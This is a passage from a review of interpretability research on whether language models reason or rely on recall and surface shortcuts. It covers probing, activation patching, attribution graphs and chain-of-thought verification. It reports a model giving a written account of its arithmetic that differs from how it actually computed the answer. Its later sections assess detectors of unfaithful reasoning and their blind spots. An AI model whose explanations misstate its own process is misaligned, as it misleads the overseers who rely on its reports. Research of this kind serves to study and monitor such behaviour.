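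Next they switched off each kind of head in turn. Removing the object-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Removing the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. They found the same overall pattern across 15 models, and take it as evidence that pattern matching produces the human-like answers.

Part of this result follows from the design of the comparison. People's accuracy varies with the objects in a scene, and a head that ignores objects can't track that variation. It is harder to explain in this way why removing the object-sensitive heads also weakened the models' preference for the correct answers. But these heads tend to lie in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything the model computes later. The study also didn't examine the heads of the four models accessed only through their providers, including DeepSeek-R1 and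 GPT-5.2, so it is unknown whether the most accurate models rely on the same kind of head.

### Problems with no published answer

All of these tests start from something familiar. A more direct way to rule out recitation is to ask questions whose answers nobody has published. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are numbers that a model would be unlikely to guess. The researchers describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result using known techniques. The models worked as agents that could write and run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web.

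Many of the problems are altered versions of published calculations, so they resemble the altered riddles but are much harder. One starts from a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting conditions from a related paper although the prompt specified different ones. These mistakes are similar to answering an altered riddle with the original riddle's answer. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems.

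GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers can't have come from the published literature. Some of the specialists had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a few answers might have leaked to the companies that train the models. But leaks can't explain several correct answers that the researchers first marked wrong. When the specialists checked these, they found errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answers. A model that had memorised a leaked answer would have repeated the specialist's mistake.

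Open problems support the same conclusion, since they have no stored answer. Chandra and colleagues mention several in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which had a million-dollar prize. Recall of stored answers is therefore wrong as a general account of what language models do.

The models still relied heavily on memory. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the physics problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Many of the problems depend on formulas that the prompts didn't give, so the models must have learned a large part of the research literature. But they couldn't have learned the finished answers, so they had to choose the right formulas, adapt them and carry out the calculation.

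The researchers graded only the final numbers, so the results don't show how the models reached them. A model might have derived the equations afresh, modified a memorized derivation, or written a program that found the answer numerically. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggested to Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. In his account, they stitch together pieces of reasoning like those in their training data. Correct answers to new problems don't refute this, because a model could solve a new problem by combining familiar pieces. His idea would be easier to test if it predicted which new problems a model will fail.

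Success on new problems is also weak evidence of how the same model handles familiar ones. A model that has memorized an answer has less need to work it out, and the memorized answer will usually be right. GPT-6 Astra could adapt a black-hole calculation to four dimensions and still choose the Danube because it is famous.

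## How a model picks an option internally

Researchers can study how an open model picks an answer by recording and changing its internal activations. They have done this mostly with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a prompt asks which river flows into the Black Sea, lists (A) Thames, (B) Rhine, (C) Danube and (D) Seine on separate lines, and ends with "Answer: (". To reply with "C", the model has to evaluate the rivers, select the Danube and find its letter.

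The order of the text limits when the model can do each of these things. The activations at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. At the end of the Rhine's line, the model can use the question, the Thames and the Rhine, but not the Danube. At the final opening bracket, it can use the question and all the options.

### Reading activations and changing them

To find out whether a model marks an option as right when it reads it, researchers can train a probe. They record the activations at the end of each option's line for many questions, and train a simple classifier to tell the right options from the wrong ones. A linear probe computes

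score = w · r + b

where r is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction among all possible activations, and the score measures how far r lies along it. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, which has a different right answer, and overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the clean prompt's answer, the overwritten activations affect the choice. The usual measure is

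patching faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

where ℓ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer, meaning the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "C" is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 after patching. The patching faithfulness is then 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the logit. The name is confusing, because "faithfulness" usually means the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced an answer. This formula measures only the effect of a patch.

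### The heads that produce the letter

Early work focused on the last step, producing the answer letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on MMLU exam questions. Every attention head and every MLP (a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's activations separately) adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions, and patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

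The most interesting of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final token to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. But the letter C comes before the word "Danube", so the activations at that letter can't show whether the Danube is right. Lieberum and colleagues found other heads, which they called content gatherers, that carry information from the text of the right option to the final token, where the correct letter heads use it.

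The researchers suspected that the correct letter heads identify "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was only partly right. The researchers also left open how the model determines which option is correct.

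In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) extended this work to three smaller open models. They took questions that a model answered correctly whichever position the correct option was in, and copied the final token's activations from one version of a question into another. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying these activations at layer 24 switched the answer to the other version's letter, and a single attention head was responsible. Later layers mainly made the chosen letter more probable.

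Unusual labels needed more processing. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right labels only in late layers, layer 29 in Olmo's case. So these models seem to select an option before they have fully determined its label.

### What the model has worked out before the end

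Both studies intervened mainly at the final token, so they could have missed a decision the model had already made. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and on 100 questions that require no knowledge, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

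Probes trained at the end of each option's line to tell whether that option was right did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers onwards. The probes trained on the science questions also picked the right colour every time in the middle and late layers, without retraining. The signal is therefore not specific to science vocabulary, though it could still depend on the layout, which was the same for both sets of questions.

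However, this signal may not measure an option's merit. Wong and colleagues treat the correct option and the model's choice as nearly the same thing, which is reasonable on easy questions. But a model that chose a river because it was the most famous could produce the same signal for that river.

They then trained a four-way probe to identify which option had won. In the middle layers, the probe could identify the winner at the end of the last option's line, before the model had processed "Answer". At the answer tokens, it could do this only in late layers.

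In these prompts, the third option is always C, so a probe that finds "C" might be detecting either the winner's letter or its place in the list. To tell which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the options in order. If the rivers are now labelled B, D, A and C, the Danube is still third, but the right letter is A. In the middle layers, after the last option, the unchanged probe could still identify the winner's place but not its letter. Later, near the end of the prompt, it could identify the letter but not the place.

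The patching results were more complicated. In each corrupted prompt, the right option and a wrong one had swapped either their letters or their texts. Wong and colleagues changed the activations at the ends of both options' lines, but only along the direction that the correctness probe had found. They could copy a signal to the option with the same letter or to the option with the same text.

| Model | Swapped in the corrupted prompt | Patching faithfulness, matched by letter | Patching faithfulness, matched by text |
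|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Matching by letter had a clear effect, so the mark at the end of an option's line influences the answer. Wong and colleagues take the difference between the columns as a sign that the mark is tied to the letter, but a plain mark meaning "this option is right" would also produce it. Suppose the Danube and the Rhine swap places, so that C is now the Rhine. Copying C's mark from the original prompt to C in the new one labels the Rhine as right and pushes the model towards C. Copying the Danube's mark to the Danube's new line changes nothing, because the Danube is right in both prompts.

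The researchers also patched the signal for the winner. Patching it at the end of the last option's line, where it was easy to read, had almost no effect on the answer. The effect rose sharply only at the final opening bracket. Wong and colleagues conclude that models choose a winner soon after the last option and attach its letter later. The probe results fit this account, but the patching doesn't show that the early winner signal controls the answer. The final token may instead attend to the marks on the individual options, or the model may use the early signal in a form that the probe didn't capture.

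A signal can also have different effects in different prompts. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026), three small models read facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and a question about one of the two people. Shu found a direction in the activations that represents how the two colours are related, largely regardless of whom the question is about. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change along this direction had opposite effects on the choice in two kinds of prompt. Finding the same information in both kinds of prompt would not have revealed this difference.

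Wong and colleagues had two fairly small models answer with a single letter, without letting them reason first, and didn't test for position bias.

### When the model can't judge an option in advance

A mark at the end of each option is often called a "correct answer feature". It can't be the whole mechanism, because the model can't judge some options at that point. Suppose the question is which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the options are (A) rock and (B) paper. Whether rock wins depends on option B, which the model hasn't read yet when it reaches the end of option A. If the question comes after the options, the model can't judge any of them as it reads them, because it hasn't read the question yet.

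Models can still do well when the options come first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6% of ARC-Easy questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the right letter were nearly identical for the two orders, as they were in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on simpler tasks, such as finding a given word among the options. The model can't have marked the right option in advance when the options came first, so the overlap suggests that such marks aren't the main mechanism when the question comes first either.

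The evidence for that stronger conclusion is limited to Llama 3 models and to heads that affect the output directly. Marks could still affect the answer indirectly, or through those same heads. Accuracy was also usually slightly lower when the options came first, which is consistent with marks helping when they are available.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for both mechanisms in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the basic task, the model had to pick the one item in a list that fit a description, such as the only fruit. When the description came after the list, a small set of attention heads in the middle layers did the matching. An attention head computes a query at the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. In these "filter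 heads", the query at the end of the prompt represented the description, such as "is this a fruit?"

To test this, the researchers copied the filter heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then favoured the fruit in the new list. The same heads also worked for finding people by profession, but almost never for finding words that rhyme. Switching off 79 of them, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, reduced accuracy to 22.5% on questions the model had got right, while switching off 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. In a multiple-choice version of the task, switching off 45 filter heads reduced accuracy to 0.4%.

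When the description came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that the model was marking each item as it read it. To test this, they replaced every item's activations with activations from prompts with other descriptions, chosen so that only one item carried a "match" mark. That item fitted neither the original description nor the one they had copied into the end of the prompt, but the model still chose it, provided that the copied description went into the early or middle layers. When the description came after the list, adding a mark in this way had little influence.

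The filter heads remained partly active even when the description came first, so the two mechanisms seem to run in parallel, with marks dominating when the model can make them in time. This is compatible with the nearly identical lists of heads, because the heads that most directly raise the right letter's score may only pass on a choice made elsewhere, as Chinchilla's correct letter heads depend on the content gatherers. They would then appear on the list whether the model had chosen the option from marks or by matching at the end. To explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to attribution graphs.

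### When only the letter is wrong

If choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps, a model can get the first right and the second wrong. It might correctly select the Danube internally but answer "A" when the Danube is listed under another letter. On an exam, this would look like a lack of knowledge. If the model often defaulted to "A", it would appear in a reordering test to choose by position without comparing the options, even though its comparison was sound.

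Lieberum and colleagues scored Chinchilla models on MMLU either by the letter the model gave the highest probability or by the answer text it gave the highest probability. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% by text. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text, so it did not share the smaller model's difficulty with letters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test to isolate this failure. Their prompts state the answer outright, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and then list four colours under letters. Every model they tested could always give the colour in words, so a model that fails with letters must be having trouble with the format. Olmo 7B learned the format abruptly, with accuracy rising from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some versions from that stage of training still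 did poorly on real exams, but the letter format was no longer the main obstacle.

A model may also contain a better answer than the one it gives. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) examined 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found "select-and-copy" heads, mostly in the middle layers, that attend to the end of the right option's line. They treated a head's answer as the option whose key best matched its query. For Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, the best head was right 64.0% of the time and the model 39.2%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, where the best head scored 62.5% and the model 59.1%. Switching off all the select-and-copy heads reduced the model's accuracy to nearly random, so the model depends on them.

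Attaching the wrong letter does not explain all of the difference between the head and the model. Tulchinskii and colleagues picked the best head using a small set of questions with known answers, which gave it an advantage over the model's own output. Later layers may also have overridden a good choice because of a surface cue. Correcting the model's output for its preferred letters narrowed the gap, so these preferences explain part of it. Showing the model worked examples also helped, which suggests that the format caused some of the trouble.

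### Separate scores or relational comparison

A model could produce all the multiple-choice results above by scoring each river separately as it reads it, without relational comparison. Filter heads also match each item separately against the description. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) suggests that models may choose the least bad option without finding any option clearly right, but separate scoring would also produce that behaviour.

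A linear probe can't settle the matter. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, explains why, using a small model that read pairs of replies, one of which a person had preferred. A probe trained on the difference between the two replies' activations, h_A and h_B, seems to read a comparison. But

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

so it gives each reply a separate score and subtracts one from the other. Kirin's probe for differences identified the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, and a probe trained on single replies did so in 60.8%.

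Nonlinear networks can compare two replies directly instead of scoring each one separately. Kirin trained one network to read both replies together, which reached 65.6%, and another to score each reply alone, which reached 64.9%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, too wide to settle whether reading the replies together helps.

An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a different classifier and concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison. Kirin has withdrawn that conclusion. The test always put the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reversed the order, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19.2%. Tools for studying models can therefore learn shortcuts too.

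The clearest account of an internal comparison comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and followed the computation:

1. The model represents the size of each number along a direction in its activations.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the model now holds both sizes along nearly perpendicular directions.
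3. Neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes within limited ranges, for example only when both numbers are small.
4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into one signal for which number is larger.

Patching supports each step. The final signal records the larger number's position, not its value. When the researchers copied activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the copied activations encoded that the first number was larger. With three numbers, the model recorded at the second and third numbers whether each was the largest so far, and an attention head combined these results at the end.

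This is a real comparison of two values, and a shortcut based on order or fame couldn't do it. It is still independent scoring, since each number's score is its size. The result also covers only one model and pairs of numbers that differ by at least 10. Hindupur and colleagues showed that changing these signals can change the answer, but they didn't rule out other ways the model could reach it.

The same model can also contain both surface matching and something deeper. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies models that can match pictures either by the objects in them or by an abstract relation. In two larger models, the activations grouped pictures first by object and then, in later layers, by relation. In the smallest model, they never grouped pictures by relation. A correct answer from the larger models therefore shows only that something overrode any tendency towards surface matching,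 not that the tendency was absent. The evidence for the two stages is the similarity between activations for different pictures, which is weaker evidence than patching. The relation studied is also one within the pictures, not between competing options.

To test for relational comparison, researchers could ask a model for the median of 2, 5 and 8. They could then replace the activations for 8 with those for 1 and check whether the model's internal choice changes from 5 to 2, which couldn't happen if the model scored each number independently.

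## Tracing an answer to inputs and internal features

Activation patching works best when researchers already suspect which activations matter. Attribution methods work backwards from the answer, dividing the credit for it among possible causes. These causes can be words in the prompt, components inside the model or training texts.

Input attribution considers only the words of the prompt. The simplest way to do it is to delete each word in turn. For the question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?", let F be the logit of "Danube" minus the logit of "Rhine", so that a positive F means the model prefers the Danube. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 3.0 for the full question. Blanking out single words might then give:

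| Word blanked out | F afterwards | Attribution (fall in F) |
|---|---|---|
| longer | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Danube | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Rhine | 3.7 | −0.7 |

Rerunning the model for every word is slow when the prompt is long, so researchers often use gradients instead. The gradient is the rate at which F changes when some number inside the model changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the words at once. The attribution of word i is

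e_i · ∂F/∂e_i

where e_i is the list of numbers that represents the word as it enters the model. The result estimates what deleting the word would do if F kept changing at the same rate all the way, which it often doesn't.

In the example, "Danube" gets most of the credit, but this doesn't help to identify the model's rule, because a model that compares lengths and a model that relies on fame both depend on that word. The low score for "longer" is more informative, since a model that compares lengths needs some indication that the question is about length, though the rest of the sentence might provide it. Position gets no score, because there is no word to delete. A researcher who suspected position bias would find it by swapping the names, but one who didn't might see the high score for "Danube" and think nothing was wrong.

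Adebayo and colleagues tested this weakness in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on planted artefacts, then checked whether several kinds of explanation revealed them. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Input attribution also sometimes pointed to artefacts the model didn't use.

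### Neurons for Bible verses

The same calculation can score a model's neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of F with respect to that activation. This can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, because a neuron may respond to something not mentioned in the prompt.

In 2024, the research lab Transluce introduced Monitor, a tool for finding the neurons behind an answer. Monitor labels each neuron with a short description written by another language model. When Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, Monitor linked the error to neurons for the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These associations may explain the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce switched off the verse neurons, the model's accuracy on comparisons of this kind rose by 21 percentage points.

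The repair shows that these neurons contributed to the errors, but not that the model was ordering the numbers as verses. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and its description may mention only one of them. The "verse" neurons might also respond to software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8 too. If they do, and the model was ordering the numbers as versions, switching the neurons off would have the same effect.

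Another possible explanation is that the model just became less inclined to pick longer numbers. In pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, the wrong choice is always the number with more digits, so this change would raise accuracy whatever had caused the errors.

Other questions could separate these explanations. With 9.8 and 9.83, the longer number is larger and would also be the later verse. If switching off the neurons only reduced a preference for longer numbers, accuracy on such pairs should fall. If the neurons put verses in order, switching them off should also make the model worse at saying whether verse 9:8 or 9:11 comes later.

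### How an attribution graph is built

A list of influential neurons doesn't show how they work together. An attribution graph tries to show this for one prompt, by mapping the influences that lead from the input words through internal features to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Its best-known applications are in a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers build a graph in five steps:

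1. They train a more readable replacement for the model's MLP blocks. It consists of "features", artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time, so that each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
2. They fit the replacement to one prompt. Wherever it fails to reproduce the original activations, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed which tokens each attention head attends to.
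3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on the features after it and on the answer.
4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They group related features by hand, then suppress or activate the groups in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

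The influence of a source feature s on a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its linear influence, meaning how much the target's input rises for each unit of a_s. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three features feed into a feature for saying "Austin". "Texas" has an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5, "capital" has 3 and 0.4, and "Dallas" has 2 and 0.15. Their contributions are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, so "Texas" supplies 57% of the total of 3.5. The contributions add up in this simple way only because the researchers have held the attention fixed.

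The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output in a different way from the original. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Goodfire's outside replication, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, reports a similar figure of 59%. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature in the original model, the influences in the graphs predicted the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but the predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

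Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public software library tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

A feature's label can mislead in the same way as a neuron's description. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. Both responded to text about green and favoured words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature mattered for colour codes. Suppressing it when the model was asked for the hex value of green changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

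The same report measures how often such labels mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 saw ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. A score of 0 meant it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the words that each feature favoured and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that descriptions based on activating texts, like those in Monitor, are weak evidence of what a component does to a particular answer.

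### Two steps and a shortcut at once

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these, together with features for naming a capital, favoured "Austin". "Dallas" features also favoured "Austin" directly.

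Interventions confirmed the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce.

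The swap shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not that it contributed most to the original one. Both routes were active together, so even this one answer can't be classified as only a shortcut or only reasoning. This seems normal, because Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

### Adding without carrying

A model can add correctly by combining rules that look crude on their own. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features gave an approximate sum near 92. Another group represented the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these led to 95.

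When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its written explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add, but the model had used a different method. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with the rough estimate and the last digit computed side by side. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

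Suppressing features gave mixed but mostly supportive results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that final digits of 6 and 6 would have given.

Although the model uses a memorised rule for last digits and a heuristic estimate, it isn't relying on surface cues, because the digits determine the right answer. It also applies the rule in text that looks nothing like a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose numbering counts from 1959, and helped the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.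 The model had therefore learned something about adding digits that didn't depend on the wording of a sum.

### Weighing two diagnoses

The medical case comes closer to a choice between options. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for if they could check only one. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

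The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model activated features for it. Most of their input came from pregnancy features, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including visual problems. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

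So the model had more than one diagnosis available, and its answer depended on which was stronger. It could have produced this result by scoring each diagnosis independently and then naming another symptom of the stronger one. A doctor who wants to tell two diagnoses apart needs relational comparison, because the best question is one whose answer would differ between them. Asking about visual disturbances is a good choice under either rule.

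Another case shows that the rules can be hard to tell apart even with a graph. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question is very useful for distinguishing heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the man's symptoms fed only weakly into those for acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. It might instead have been responding to how quickly acute coronary syndrome can kill.

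One test would keep the leading diagnosis fixed and swap the features of its rival for those of another condition. If the model chooses questions that separate the two diagnoses, it should choose a different question whenever the old one no longer separates them. If it only looks for a symptom of the leading diagnosis, the swap should have little effect on its choice.

Although all these cases had textbook symptoms, the model used many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound than others. In the case of a woman with a sudden severe headache, for example, it activated features for meningitis, which was not a likely diagnosis.

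### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even these explanations cover only a small part of what the model did. The cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work in intermediate steps, but not how often it does.

Some failures come from holding attention fixed, because the graph then doesn't explain why each head attends to particular tokens. In one multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show why the model had picked that letter. When Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graph, they could trace the choice to features marking the right option, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

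Kamath and colleagues used the extended method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and others when the two clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

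The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23 by using features for numbers that are 5 apart, apparently without first computing the sum. A model can therefore judge an option by the property the question asks about without working out the answer. If it did this for every option in a list, it would be using independent scoring.

### Automating the verdict

Reading attribution graphs by hand is slow, so researchers have trained classifiers to do it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect wrong steps in a chain of thought. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, builds a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B writes and summarises the graph in statistics, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they are connected. A classifier learns from labelled examples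 which statistics go with errors.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Best rival method | Classifier trained on another task (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% |
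| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% |

The classifier beat every competing method on the task it was trained on but transferred poorly to others. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on Boolean logic, it did slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the accuracy on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K, so one classifier can cover several tasks if it has examples of errors from each. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones.

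The strength and influence of the active features mattered more than the shape of the graph, although Zhao and colleagues describe errors as having structural fingerprints. Removing the statistics about how features are connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%.

In one case, the researchers also used the graph to repair an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer of 147. As with the Bible verses, this shows that the feature contributed to the error, though this repair is a single example.

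Even a perfect version of this classifier wouldn't detect shortcuts, because it learns to separate right steps from wrong ones. If a model correctly chose the Danube because the river is famous, the step would still be right. To train a shortcut detector, researchers would need examples labelled by how the model reached its answer, which is what they are trying to find out.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines the process more directly with a method called CIE-Scorer. For each sentence of a chain of thought, the method builds a small attribution graph and condenses it into a list of numbers, and it represents the written text by the model's average activations over that sentence. It then measures how much the two resulting sequences differ, both in content and in how the sentences relate to each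 other. A large difference is treated as a sign that the written reasoning doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

On four sets of chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, CIE-Scorer's accuracy ranged from 69% on logic puzzles to 78% on factual and biology questions. A language model that judged only the text scored between 53% and 74%. On the logic puzzles, a detector trained on biology had a slightly higher F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, than one trained on the puzzles. When a detector was trained on algebra problems and tested on another subject, or the reverse, its F1 score was usually less than half that of a detector trained on the subject being tested.

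These figures measure agreement with human annotators, who looked for visible signs such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. The annotators couldn't observe the model's process, so they could have labelled an explanation "faithful" if it read well but was false. CIE-Scorer is also trained on the same labels, to make its distance small for chains labelled faithful and large for the others. A large distance therefore means that a chain resembles those the annotators rejected, but not necessarily that its text disagrees with the model's computation.

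### Tracing an answer to training data

Attribution can also go back to the texts that shaped the model. The direct test would be to train the model again without a particular document and see whether its answer changes, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of document d on an answer ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Here ∇log p(d) is the direction that the model's parameters would move in to make the document more probable, and ∇log p(answer) is the corresponding direction for the answer. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. The influence is large and positive when learning the document would also make the answer more likely.

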